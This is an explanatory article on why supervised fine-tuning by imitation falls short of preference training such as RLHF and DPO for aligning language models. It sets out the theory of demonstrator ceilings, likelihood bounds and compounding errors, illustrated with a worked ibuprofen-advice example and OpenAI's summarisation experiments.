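# Limits of imitation learning for aligning language models with human preferences

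## Imitation, accuracy and preference: the terms and the training methods

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded examples of someone performing it. Engineers applied it to self-driving vehicles in the 1980s and later to helicopters, robot arms and video games. It is now the usual first step in turning a language model (a program that produces text) into an assistant that answers questions. Here the examples, called demonstrations, are prompts paired with answers. The source of the answers, called the demonstrator, may be an expert, a hired writer or another model.

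Imitation learning is appealing because people can often demonstrate good behaviour more easily than they can write a rule for scoring it. But as Foster, Block and Misra explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), the learner sees what the demonstrator did and tries to do about as well on a reward it never observes. The theory also doesn't assume that the demonstrator performed the task optimally.

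That gap matters for assistants because people want an answer to be more than true. When people choose between two answers, a true one can still lose, and it can also fail to help the person who asked. "Alignment" is the work of making a model behave as people intend. Imitating good answers is the oldest method for this and the one that needs the fewest resources.

### Learning from demonstrations

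A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters to make the token that comes next in the text more probable. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of "The quick brown fox", after which training raises the probability of "jumps".

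A pre-trained model continues text in whatever way its training text makes likely, which is often not what a user wants. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. An assistant should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Developers therefore have to select the behaviour they want from everything the model has learned.

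Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes that selection by example. Developers gather demonstrations and carry on with next-token training on those alone. For a prompt *x* and a demonstrated answer of *T* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*_T, the quantity that training drives down is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the demonstrated token, given the prompt and the answer up to that point. The logarithm is there for convenience: the probability of a whole answer is a product of many small numbers, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole answer then has probability 0.36, and the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. A model that knew nothing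 and spread its bets evenly over 32,000 tokens would incur a loss of 10.37 on every one of them.

No term in this formula measures how good the answer is. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) restates the loss in terms of a training target that, at each step, puts probability 1 on the demonstrated token and 0 on every other. The loss therefore penalizes probability placed on a harmless synonym exactly as much as the same probability placed on a dangerous mistake. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) derives the direction in which SFT moves the model and finds that every demonstrated token receives the same positive credit, so the name of a drug counts as much as the filler words before it.

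Researchers in robotics call this procedure behaviour cloning, and Foster and colleagues describe it as the simplest approach to imitation learning. It reduces the problem to predicting the demonstrator's next action. For a language model the action is the next token, so *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) treats SFT as behaviour cloning. There are more elaborate kinds of imitation, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner tries to recover a reward that would explain the demonstrator's choices. But Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues note in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that plain next-token prediction remains the dominant form because it is simple and scales well. They count pre-training as imitation too.

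*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training models, offers the rule of thumb that imitation can teach a model anything a person can demonstrate but nothing a person can only judge. It adds that a model trained this way can at best match its demonstrator. Both are practitioners' maxims rather than theorems, and both need qualifying. These limits do not make SFT dispensable, since the search agent in the same work needed a round of SFT before it produced anything well-formed enough to grade.

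### Learning from judgments

Preference training uses people's judgments of answers. Many qualities people want in an answer, such as tact or a suitable tone, have no single correct wording. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The method they survey, RLHF, became standard after OpenAI used it for InstructGPT. It begins with a model that has already been through SFT.

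First, people see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change and suggests checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, which was more accurate but also longer, more courteous and more cautious. The recorded choice does not show which of these qualities led the user to prefer it.

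Next, developers fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number *r*(*x*, *y*). They fit it so that the difference between two scores equals the log odds that people choose one answer over the other:

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x)} = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2).$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a person picks the first answer over the second. Statisticians know this as the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that people should pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting consists of maximising the probability of the choices people actually made, which amounts to minimising

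$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns log odds back into a probability. Only differences enter the formula. Adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt would change nothing, so a score has no meaning on its own: it cannot certify an answer as good, only as likelier to be chosen than some other answer.

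Developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In SFT, by contrast, the model trains only on text that the demonstrator produced. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

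in which $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the SFT model it started from, and the first term is the average score of the answers that $\pi$ writes. The second term is a penalty for drifting. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have moved from those of the old one, and $\beta$ sets the price. An answer that the new model gives ten times as readily as the SFT model did loses about 2.3$\beta$ points. Without the penalty, the language model could wander into regions where the reward model has seen no human choices, and there it could collect high scores for answers that no person would pick.

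The penalty keeps a preference-trained model close to the imitation-trained model it came from, so experiments seldom test preference learning by itself. Most compare imitation alone with imitation followed by further training.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the same pairs, using the same Bradley-Terry formula, to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with the SFT model as the reference.

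*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes SFT as a behaviourist approach and RLHF as a cognition-driven one. A developer who wants good summaries can use SFT to copy good examples without specifying what makes them good. With RLHF, the developer tries to infer the user's underlying objective and then optimises for it. The paper states that RLHF assumes a numerical score can represent what the user wants and a trained model can approximate that score.

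### Four answers about ibuprofen

Suppose a user writes: "I take tablets for my blood pressure. Is it safe to take ibuprofen for my sore knees?" An assistant might give any of these answers.

- Answer A: "Not without checking first. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure."
- Answer B: A page in the style of a pharmacology textbook. Ibuprofen belongs to the non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), which block the production of prostaglandins and so can make the body retain sodium and narrow its blood vessels. The page goes on to trial results, drug classes and monitoring.
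- Answer C: "It may not be, and the risk depends on your tablets. Which ones do you take, and is one of them a water tablet? Please don't start ibuprofen until a pharmacist or doctor has checked the combination. Ask them whether paracetamol would suit you instead."
- Answer D: "Yes, that's fine. You can buy ibuprofen without a prescription and it doesn't interfere with blood pressure tablets, so there's no need to worry."

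Answer D is wrong. The NHS, Britain's health service, tells people on medicines for high blood pressure to speak to their doctor before they start ibuprofen (*Cautions with other medicines*). *OTC analgesics and drug interactions*, a review of over-the-counter painkillers, cites a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which NSAIDs raised mean blood pressure by 5.0 mm Hg.

The question in answer C is also well grounded. In *Comparative effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) on blood pressure*, systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) was 2 mm Hg higher in patients on NSAIDs than in those on paracetamol, and 6 mm Hg higher among those who also took a beta-blocker. *The effects of lumiracoxib 100 mg once daily vs. ibuprofen* compared high-dose ibuprofen with another anti-inflammatory drug, and ibuprofen did worst in patients on ACE inhibitors or angiotensin receptor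 blockers, two other common types of tablet. The studies disagree on which blood pressure tablet makes the combination riskiest, but in both the tablet matters. It also matters for the kidneys. *Hospitalisations Related to the Combination of ACE Inhibitors and/or Angiotensin Receptor Blockers* describes the "triple whammy", in which taking an NSAID with one of those two types and a diuretic (a water tablet) raises the risk of acute kidney injury. HEARTe's *Heart Education Awareness Resource and Training through eLearning*, a Scottish training course, includes a scripted pharmacy scene about this request, in which the staff ask the customer what else she takes and the pharmacist steers her to paracetamol.

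*Accuracy* is whether an answer's statements are true or match a result that someone can check. A pharmacist checking the four answers for accuracy would mark each statement true or false and pass any answer with no false statements. A, B and C would pass with the same mark, and D would fail. The best part of answer C is a question, which this check can't reward because a question is neither true nor false. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction between whether a program passes its tests, which is a yes-or-no matter, and the quality of its code, which seems more like a continuum.

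*Preference satisfaction* is how often people choose an answer over the alternatives they are shown. It depends on who is choosing. A pharmacology student might pick B, while a worried user who can't check the answers might well pick D. Preference satisfaction can therefore be high for an inaccurate answer or low for an accurate one.

*Helpfulness* is how far an answer advances what the user is trying to do, in this case to ease sore knees without coming to harm. Answer C does this best. Answer A prevents the harm but doesn't ease the knees, and answer B contains what the user needs if the user can find it. In practice, researchers often measure helpfulness by preference. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used hired labelers' ratings as their main metric for helpfulness, and acknowledged that a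 labeler who reads only the prompt may misjudge what the user intended. Measuring helpfulness by preference is reasonable when people can recognise a helpful answer, but when they can't, as with answer D, it counts a harmful answer as helpful.

*Values* are the priorities that govern a model's conduct across situations, including those absent from its training data. A single answer cannot show them. Answer C about ibuprofen, for example, doesn't show whether the model would ask a similar question about a herbal remedy, or whether it would object when a user announces a plan to stop the tablets and plainly hopes for approval. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of "human values".

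### Helpful, honest, harmless

These wider demands are usually stated in the terms of Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who call an assistant aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant, on their account, attempts the task concisely, asks for details it lacks and redirects requests based on a mistake. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses the right degree of confidence and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless one avoids giving offence, refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. Askell and colleagues chose the three words partly because they are easy to remember, and they concede that all three are somewhat subjective.

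Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can also conflict. Askell and colleagues distinguish conflicts within one person's interests, as when an honest remark hurts the feelings of the person it is meant to help, from conflicts between people, as when one user wants help building a bomb to use against others. They expect the first kind to disappear when one considers what is best for the person overall. Conflicts between people remain, because no assistant can fully serve two people who want incompatible things. Faced with such conflicts in practice, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness while training their models, then told labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

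Honesty poses a special difficulty for imitation. Askell and colleagues argue that a model must be honest about its own knowledge and abilities, and that copying the replies of a humble, honest expert will not achieve this. For example, a travel agent can truthfully offer to book a flight, but the same offer is false when it comes from a model with no booking system. Checking the agent's reply for accuracy would not catch this problem, because the reply is true when the agent gives it.

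Suppose a developer collects many thousands of answers like the four about ibuprofen, runs the accuracy check and fine-tunes a model on those that pass. The check removes the D answers but keeps the A, B and C answers, and SFT raises the probability of every token in each of them. The model therefore also learns how often to be curt, to lecture or to ask which tablet the user takes. These frequencies depend on the mix of A, B and C answers in the training data, which the accuracy check does not control.

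## Theory of what copying correct answers guarantees

The proportions of A, B and C answers in the training data matter because a good copy of the demonstrator reproduces them. The first theoretical result favours copying, because it shows that a close enough copy does nearly as well as its demonstrator on every criterion at once, including criteria that nobody considered when collecting the demonstrations.

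### Why a close copy scores like its demonstrator

Invented scores for the four ibuprofen answers illustrate the argument. Accuracy is either 1 or 0, and preference is the share of users who would choose the answer over a typical alternative.

| Answer | Accuracy | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| A (curt warning) | 1 | 0.3 |
| B (textbook page) | 1 | 0.4 |
| C (asks which tablets) | 1 | 0.9 |
| D (false reassurance) | 0 | 0.6 |

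Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the demonstrator gives answer $y$ to a prompt, and $q(y)$ the probability that the copy does. The total variation distance between them is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|.$$

This is the amount of probability one would have to shift between answers to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical habits and 1 for two writers who never give the same answer. Now take any criterion $r$ that scores answers from 0 to 1. The demonstrator's average lead over the copy is

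$$\sum_y \big(p(y)-q(y)\big)\,r(y) \;\le \sum_{y:\,p(y)>q(y)} \big(p(y)-q(y)\big) = d.$$

Answers that the copy gives more often than the demonstrator does cannot increase the demonstrator's lead. Each answer that the copy gives less often adds at most the difference in probability to that lead, since no score exceeds 1.

Suppose the demonstrator writes A, B and C equally often, while the copy writes each of them 30% of the time and D the other 10%. The distance is 0.1. The copy's accuracy is 0.9 and the demonstrator's is 1.0, so the copy loses as much accuracy as the bound allows. Its preference score rises from 0.533 to 0.54 because D is more popular than the average accurate answer. Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the argument shows that the copy also cannot beat the demonstrator by more than $d$.

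The definition of $d$ does not depend on the criterion, so the same distance works for accuracy, preference and helpfulness, provided each can be scored from 0 to 1. But the guarantee holds only on average over prompts from the same source as the training prompts. Values concern behavior in situations absent from the training data, which the bound does not cover.

### How many demonstrations a close copy takes

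Maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, produces a close copy under a demanding condition. Call a rule that assigns each prompt a distribution over answers a policy. The developer needs a known set of candidate policies, written $\Pi$, that includes the demonstrator's own policy and is small relative to the number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind for tasks that unfold over many steps. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, adapt them to the case where a whole answer counts as one action. If the developer picks the policy in $\Pi$ that gives $m$ demonstrations the highest probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

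$$V_{\text{demonstrator}} - V_{\text{copy}} \;\le\; d \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $V$ is the average score on any criterion from 0 to 1 and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.10.

When the demonstrator gets the best possible score on a criterion, the bound has no square root, and the same numbers give a shortfall of at most 0.01. A demonstrator who writes only A, B and C gets the best possible score on accuracy but not on preference. With the same 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is therefore ten times tighter for accuracy than for preference.

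The proof uses the squared Hellinger distance, which explains the difference. This distance is related to total variation and counts in full any probability placed on an answer the demonstrator never gives, but it counts a small shift between answers the demonstrator does give only as roughly the square of the shift. Maximum likelihood quickly removes probability from D but is slower to learn the exact balance of A, B and C. Accuracy depends only on the probability of D, but preference also depends on that balance.

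Whether any of this applies to a large language model depends on how one counts the candidates. Joshi and colleagues suggest a rough method: a network with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each has at most $2^{32N}$ settings. For a billion parameters, the bound falls below 1 only after more than 130 billion demonstrations, and a bound of 1 or more rules out nothing. They call this count crude, and it surely overstates the difficulty, since fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained model and explores few of those settings. For simple linear policies, Foster and colleagues obtain an error that shrinks roughly as the number of parameters divided by the number of demonstrations, which is less demanding but still not reassuring at a billion parameters. The theorem explains why copying can work, but doesn't guarantee that it worked for any particular assistant.

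The condition that the demonstrator belongs to $\Pi$ is harder to check. It holds only if some setting of the network's weights reproduces how often a pharmacist gives each possible answer, down to her choice of words.

### The demonstrator ceiling

The bound compares the copy only with the demonstrator, and even a perfect copy scores no higher than the demonstrator does. A demonstrator who writes A, B and C equally often scores 1.0 on accuracy and (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.9)/3, or 0.53, on preference, and so does a perfect copy. A model that always wrote C would score 1.0 on accuracy and 0.9 on preference, but collecting more demonstrations from the same person moves the copy's preference score closer to 0.53 rather than 0.9.

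Equally accurate demonstrators can put very different limits on a copy's preference score. A copy of one who always writes A scores 0.3, while a copy of one who always writes C scores 0.9. With these numbers, even the false answer D, at 0.6, would please users more often than the accurate mixture does.

A cleverer learner cannot get more out of the same demonstrations, because they don't show which accurate answers users prefer. The preference scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 can be assigned to the accurate answers A, B and C in six ways. A demonstrator who writes all three equally often produces the same training data in all six cases. Averaged over the six, each answer scores 0.53, and so does every mixture of them. Therefore, no rule for choosing among A, B and C from the demonstrations alone can beat 0.53 in all six cases. To do better, the learner needs another source of information about what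 users like. Pre-training may supply part of it, and people's comparisons of answers supply it directly.

The maxim that a copy can at best match its demonstrator applies to a copy that reproduces the demonstrator's frequencies, but developers can use a model differently. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used a temperature of zero for all its models, taking the most probable token at each step, because this performed better than more random sampling. Suppose this procedure always produces the demonstrator's most frequent answer. The model then improves on the demonstrator only if that answer is a good one. If the demonstrator writes C 40% of the time and A and B 30% each, the model always writes C and scores 0.9 on preference, against the demonstrator's 0.57. If the demonstrator instead writes A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each, the model always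 writes A and scores 0.3, against the demonstrator's 0.51.

Developers can also raise the ceiling by finding better demonstrators. The theory gives no reason to avoid copying answers that people prefer, and a team that could obtain only such answers would need little else. But in practice, people often recognise a good answer more easily than they write one, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. Training on people's judgments does not have this ceiling, and Stiennon and colleagues used it to produce summaries that people preferred to the demonstrations.

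### Correct demonstrations are not always enough

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator belongs to a small, known set of policies, which Joshi and colleagues consider too strong an assumption. A mathematics problem can have millions of valid solutions that differ in approach and wording, and predicting which one a given student will write is much harder than saying what makes a solution correct. They instead assume that the true scoring rule belongs to a small, known set $\mathcal{R}$, and they let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way.

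If the demonstrator is always correct, assuming a small set of possible scoring rules is strictly weaker than assuming a small set of possible demonstrators. Any small set of demonstrators yields an equally small set of scoring rules, because each demonstrator defines a rule that counts whatever they might write as correct. The reverse does not hold, because a single rule that allows two correct answers is compatible with infinitely many demonstrators, who differ in how often they choose each answer.

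Joshi and colleagues call an answer "correct" only if it would earn full credit, so a true answer can still fail to qualify. Under this definition, C may be the only correct answer about ibuprofen, and a demonstrator who writes A or B would fall short. The paper's negative results therefore concern favourable data, in which every demonstration is as good as an answer can be.

Theorem 1 uses two possible answers, which the paper labels only 0 and 1, and two scoring rules. For illustration, 0 here means asking the user which tablets they take, and 1 means answering without asking. The strict rule, $r_0$, gives credit only for asking, while the lenient rule, $r_{01}$, gives credit for either answer. The strict rule is the true one, and the demonstrator always asks.

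The learner now maximises likelihood over all policies that would be faultless under at least one of the two rules. On prompts in the training data, it must ask, because the demonstrator did. Its behaviour on other prompts does not affect the likelihood, which depends only on the demonstrated answers. The lenient rule fits the data, because asking earns credit under it too. So a policy that asks on every training prompt and on no others achieves the maximum likelihood. If 1,000 demonstrations come from a pool of 100,000 equally likely prompts, this policy is right at most 1% of the time. For any number of demonstrations, a large enough pool brings its score arbitrarily close to zero.

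Joshi and colleagues prove only that some maximiser of the likelihood fails in this way. The policy that always asks has the same likelihood and a perfect score. A real network trained on 1,000 prompts, all with that same response, would very probably ask on the next one, because training favours simple patterns that generalise. The theorem shows that this good outcome comes from the network and the training procedure, not from the likelihood. It also shows that demonstrations alone can't rule out the lenient rule, because they contain no examples of unacceptable answers.

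Theorem 2 shows that maximum likelihood can still fail when each scoring rule is allowed only one policy, the one that chooses evenly among all the answers the rule counts as correct. This time the maximiser is unique. Take a single prompt and two rules that both accept the answer $y^*$. The false rule accepts 100 answers, $y^*$ and 99 others. The true rule accepts 101, $y^*$ and 100 that the false rule rejects. The demonstrator always writes $y^*$. Each demonstration has probability 1/100 under the false rule's policy and 1/101 under the true rule's, so maximum likelihood selects the false rule. The resulting model writes $y^*$ once in a hundred tries and is wrong the rest of the time. More data increases the likelihood ratio in favour of the false rule, which reaches about 21,000 to 1 after 1,000 demonstrations.

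A language model would not make this mistake, because it can learn that the answer is always $y^*$. The failure in Theorem 2 occurs because the set of policies is too restricted to contain the demonstrator, while the one in Theorem 1 occurs because the set is so flexible that the data do not constrain it. Both are worst cases that Joshi and colleagues constructed to make the method fail, and neither shows how often SFT fails in practice.

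### A learner that hedges between scoring rules

The same demonstrations are enough for a different learner. Joshi and colleagues give every scoring rule in $\mathcal{R}$ a weight of 1 and then process the prompts one at a time:

1. The learner gives the answer with the most support, adding up the weights of the rules that count each answer as correct.
2. It receives a demonstration for the same prompt, with no indication of whether its own answer was right.
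3. It sets to zero the weight of every rule that counts the demonstration as wrong.
4. It doubles the weight of every rule that counts the demonstration as correct but the learner's own answer as wrong. All other weights stay as they were.

This learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, however long the sequence of prompts. The proof relies on the total weight never growing. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the demonstration has no more support than the learner's answer. Rules that accept both answers add equally to the support for each, so the rules that accept only the demonstration weigh no more in total than those that accept only the learner's answer. The update doubles the weight of the first group and sets the weight of the second to zero, so it adds no more weight than it removes.

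Meanwhile, the true rule's weight never drops to zero, because every demonstration is correct under it, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes that weight is $2^M$. It cannot exceed the total, which began at $|\mathcal{R}|$, so $2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|$. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. A plain majority vote among the rules that fit the data, without the doubling, makes nearly half a million mistakes in the worst case.

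This learner makes no mistakes on the tablets example. It always asks, because both rules accept asking and only one accepts not asking. On the example with 100 and 101 acceptable answers, it writes $y^*$, the only answer that both rules accept. It succeeds by choosing answers that many of the remaining rules accept, without finding out which rule is true.

A learner can also score well without copying the demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues describe an extreme case where every answer to every prompt is correct. The learner then needs no data to score perfectly, but it cannot reproduce the demonstrator's choices. Suppose there are twice as many prompts as demonstrations, and a coin toss fixes the demonstrator's answer to each prompt. The learner never sees at least half of the answers, so its expected total variation distance from the demonstrator is at least a quarter. Closeness to the demonstrator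 is therefore sufficient for a good score but not necessary, and matching the demonstrator's distribution can be harder than scoring well.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Syed and Schapire had a similar method in 2007, with weaker guarantees for data from an ideal demonstrator. Neither method is ready to replace SFT. A naive implementation of the weight-update learner has to track every scoring rule separately, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues leave open which set of rules to use for language models and whether an efficient approximation would work. With imperfect demonstrators, the guarantee is again relative to the demonstrator's score. For someone who writes A, B and C equally often, the guaranteed preference score is close to 0.53, as it is under the bound for copying.

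### What the likelihood leaves out

Likelihood also has a weakness outside worst-case constructions. The SFT loss treats a harmless synonym and a dangerous mistake alike, which Stiennon and colleagues gave as one reason for training on human judgments.

In an answer about ibuprofen, a model might give a probability of 0.5 to "checked" and 0.5 to "reviewed" in the phrase "until a pharmacist has checked the combination". In the sentence "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure", it might give 0.5 to "raise" and 0.5 to "lower". The loss on the demonstrated word is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69, in both places. Raising that word's probability to 0.9 would reduce the loss by 0.59 in either place.

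A developer who looks only at the loss cannot distinguish a model that makes factual errors from one that only varies its wording. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 0.69 on these two tokens. The first always gives the correct effect on blood pressure but uses each synonym half the time. The second always uses the same synonym but gives half its users the false answer that ibuprofen lowers blood pressure.

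The loss treats harmful and harmless errors alike, which matters more because no model fits its demonstrations perfectly. With a perfect fit, a word the pharmacist never writes, such as "lower", would get zero probability. If the pharmacist used "checked" and "reviewed" equally often, a loss of about 0.69 would remain even then. Real models have limited capacity, and the loss does not direct it toward preventing the errors that could hurt someone.

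Poor demonstrations raise a related problem. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of preliminary notes, shows that SFT is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the demonstrator to the model,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which researchers call the forward direction. If the demonstrator sometimes gives an answer and the model never does, the divergence is infinite. The model must therefore put some probability on everything in the data, a tendency known as mode-covering or mass-covering.

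If a careless pharmacist writes the correct answer C 90% of the time and the incorrect answer D 10% of the time, and nobody checks the data, a model that copies the pharmacist faithfully has an average loss of 0.33 per answer and is wrong 10% of the time. A model that writes D only 0.1% of the time is far more accurate, but its average loss is 0.69. SFT minimizes this loss, so it favors the faithful copy over the safer model. Checking the data for accuracy would fix this particular case.

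The reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, instead becomes infinite when the model writes something that the demonstrator never would, but it penalizes omissions only lightly. A model that always writes C has a reverse divergence of only 0.11 from the careless pharmacist. Researchers call this tendency mode-seeking, since a model that cannot match the whole distribution concentrates on its most probable region. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), citing Chan and colleagues, associates maximum likelihood with the forward divergence and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, with the reverse.

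When a model can match the demonstrator exactly, the forward and reverse divergences are both zero at the same faithful copy. When it can't, mode-seeking under the reverse divergence favours common answers, whether or not they are good. If the pharmacist had written D nine times in ten, the model would have converged on D. Training can drop answers for being bad only if it has a score for how good they are. RLHF supplies one and combines it with a reverse-direction penalty that stays finite when the model drops answers. If the SFT model writes A, B and C equally often, a model that always writes C incurs a penalty of $\beta \log 3$, or about 1.1$\beta$, whereas a forward-direction penalty would be infinite.

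### Errors that compound

Copying also has a problem that gets worse as the task gets longer. SFT trains a model on text that the demonstrator wrote, but in use the model continues its own text. One mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the classic analysis by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose that the copy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps and that after its first error it is lost for good. It makes that first error at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and then forfeits the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is

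$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} (H-t+1)\,\epsilon\,(1-\epsilon)^{t-1} \;\le\; \min(H,\; \epsilon H^2).$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the copy loses about 4.9 steps out of 100 but 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. Rajaraman and colleagues also show that no learner can avoid this quadratic growth in general. For tasks with $|\mathcal{S}|$ distinct situations and $N$ demonstrations, every method has some task on which it falls short of the expert by at least order $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$, even if it can practise the task and ask the expert what to do at each step.

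Foster and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion for the kind of training that language models receive. Their analysis replaces the error rate per step with the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in the whole sequence. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, this chance is equal whether one follows the expert's path or the copy's, so no extra loss arises in passing from one to the other. Minimising the log loss, as SFT does, controls it directly. The shortfall is then at most

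$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrated sequences and $R$ is the largest total reward a sequence can earn. If a whole answer earns a single score between 0 and 1, $R$ is 1 and the length disappears from the formula. If every step earns its own reward, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows in proportion to length instead of with its square.

The result is consistent with that of Rajaraman and colleagues, whose worst case allows a separate rule for every step, so the set of policies grows with length. A language model uses the same parameters at every token. The result still requires the expert to belong to the set of policies, and it weakens when the expert's answers vary from one occasion to the next, as any writer's do. With a single score per answer, the shortfall then shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations and still doesn't depend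 on length. With a reward at every step, the shortfall can again grow with the square of the length.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on neural-network experts, and gave each copy the same architecture as its expert to ensure that the expert belonged to the set. The shortfall did not noticeably increase with task length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but it did for a small language task, closing a string of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this increase to the expert network, which had to be more complex to handle longer strings. Nobody can ensure that a human expert belongs to the set, and if the best available policy still errs at some fixed rate per step, a loss that multiplies with length can reappear.

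## Human comparisons of imitation-trained and preference-trained models

People can judge whether imitation falls short in practice by reading answers from both kinds of model and picking the better one. OpenAI ran two large experiments of this kind, on summaries in 2020 and on general requests in 2022. Both used models of the GPT-3 family, which current assistants far surpass, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to results today. The experimental designs are still useful because OpenAI started both kinds of model from the same pre-trained networks and published enough detail to show where the gains came from.

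### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues chose summarisation because the quality of a summary is hard to measure without asking people. Their demonstrations came from Reddit, where the author of a long post often adds a short summary. After filtering, they had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and they fine-tuned models of several sizes to imitate these summaries. They also collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, made by hired labelers. They fitted reward models to these comparisons and used them to train some of the fine-tuned models further by reinforcement learning.

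Labelers compared each model's summary with the one that the post's author had written. They preferred the summary from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and the summary from an SFT model ten times as large 43% of the time. A model that wrote as well as its demonstrators would score 50%, so the large SFT model fell somewhat short of the limit of imitation, while the small preference-trained model exceeded it.

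The preference-trained models also wrote longer summaries, and labelers may have preferred them for their length alone. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a labeler's choice from which models wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the logarithm to zero estimates what labelers would have chosen had the lengths been equal. With this correction, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's score against the human summaries fell by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size. The correction may be too severe, since a longer summary can hold more of the post and no summary in this task was supposed to exceed 48 tokens.

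Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The preference-trained models scored higher than the SFT models on all four, with the largest improvement in coverage (how much of the important information the summary includes). Every model scored high on coherence, which left little room for improvement. The 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model earned a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit authors' own summaries.

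Accuracy here meant fidelity to the post. A summary with any statement absent from the post could score at most 5, even if the statement was true. By this standard, preference training made summaries more accurate as well as more popular, but labelers could still prefer the less accurate of two summaries. Stiennon and colleagues give an example from a post by a bride who dreads shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, but it also covers her worries about her bridal party. The other accurately reports her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, but leaves out nearly everything else. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

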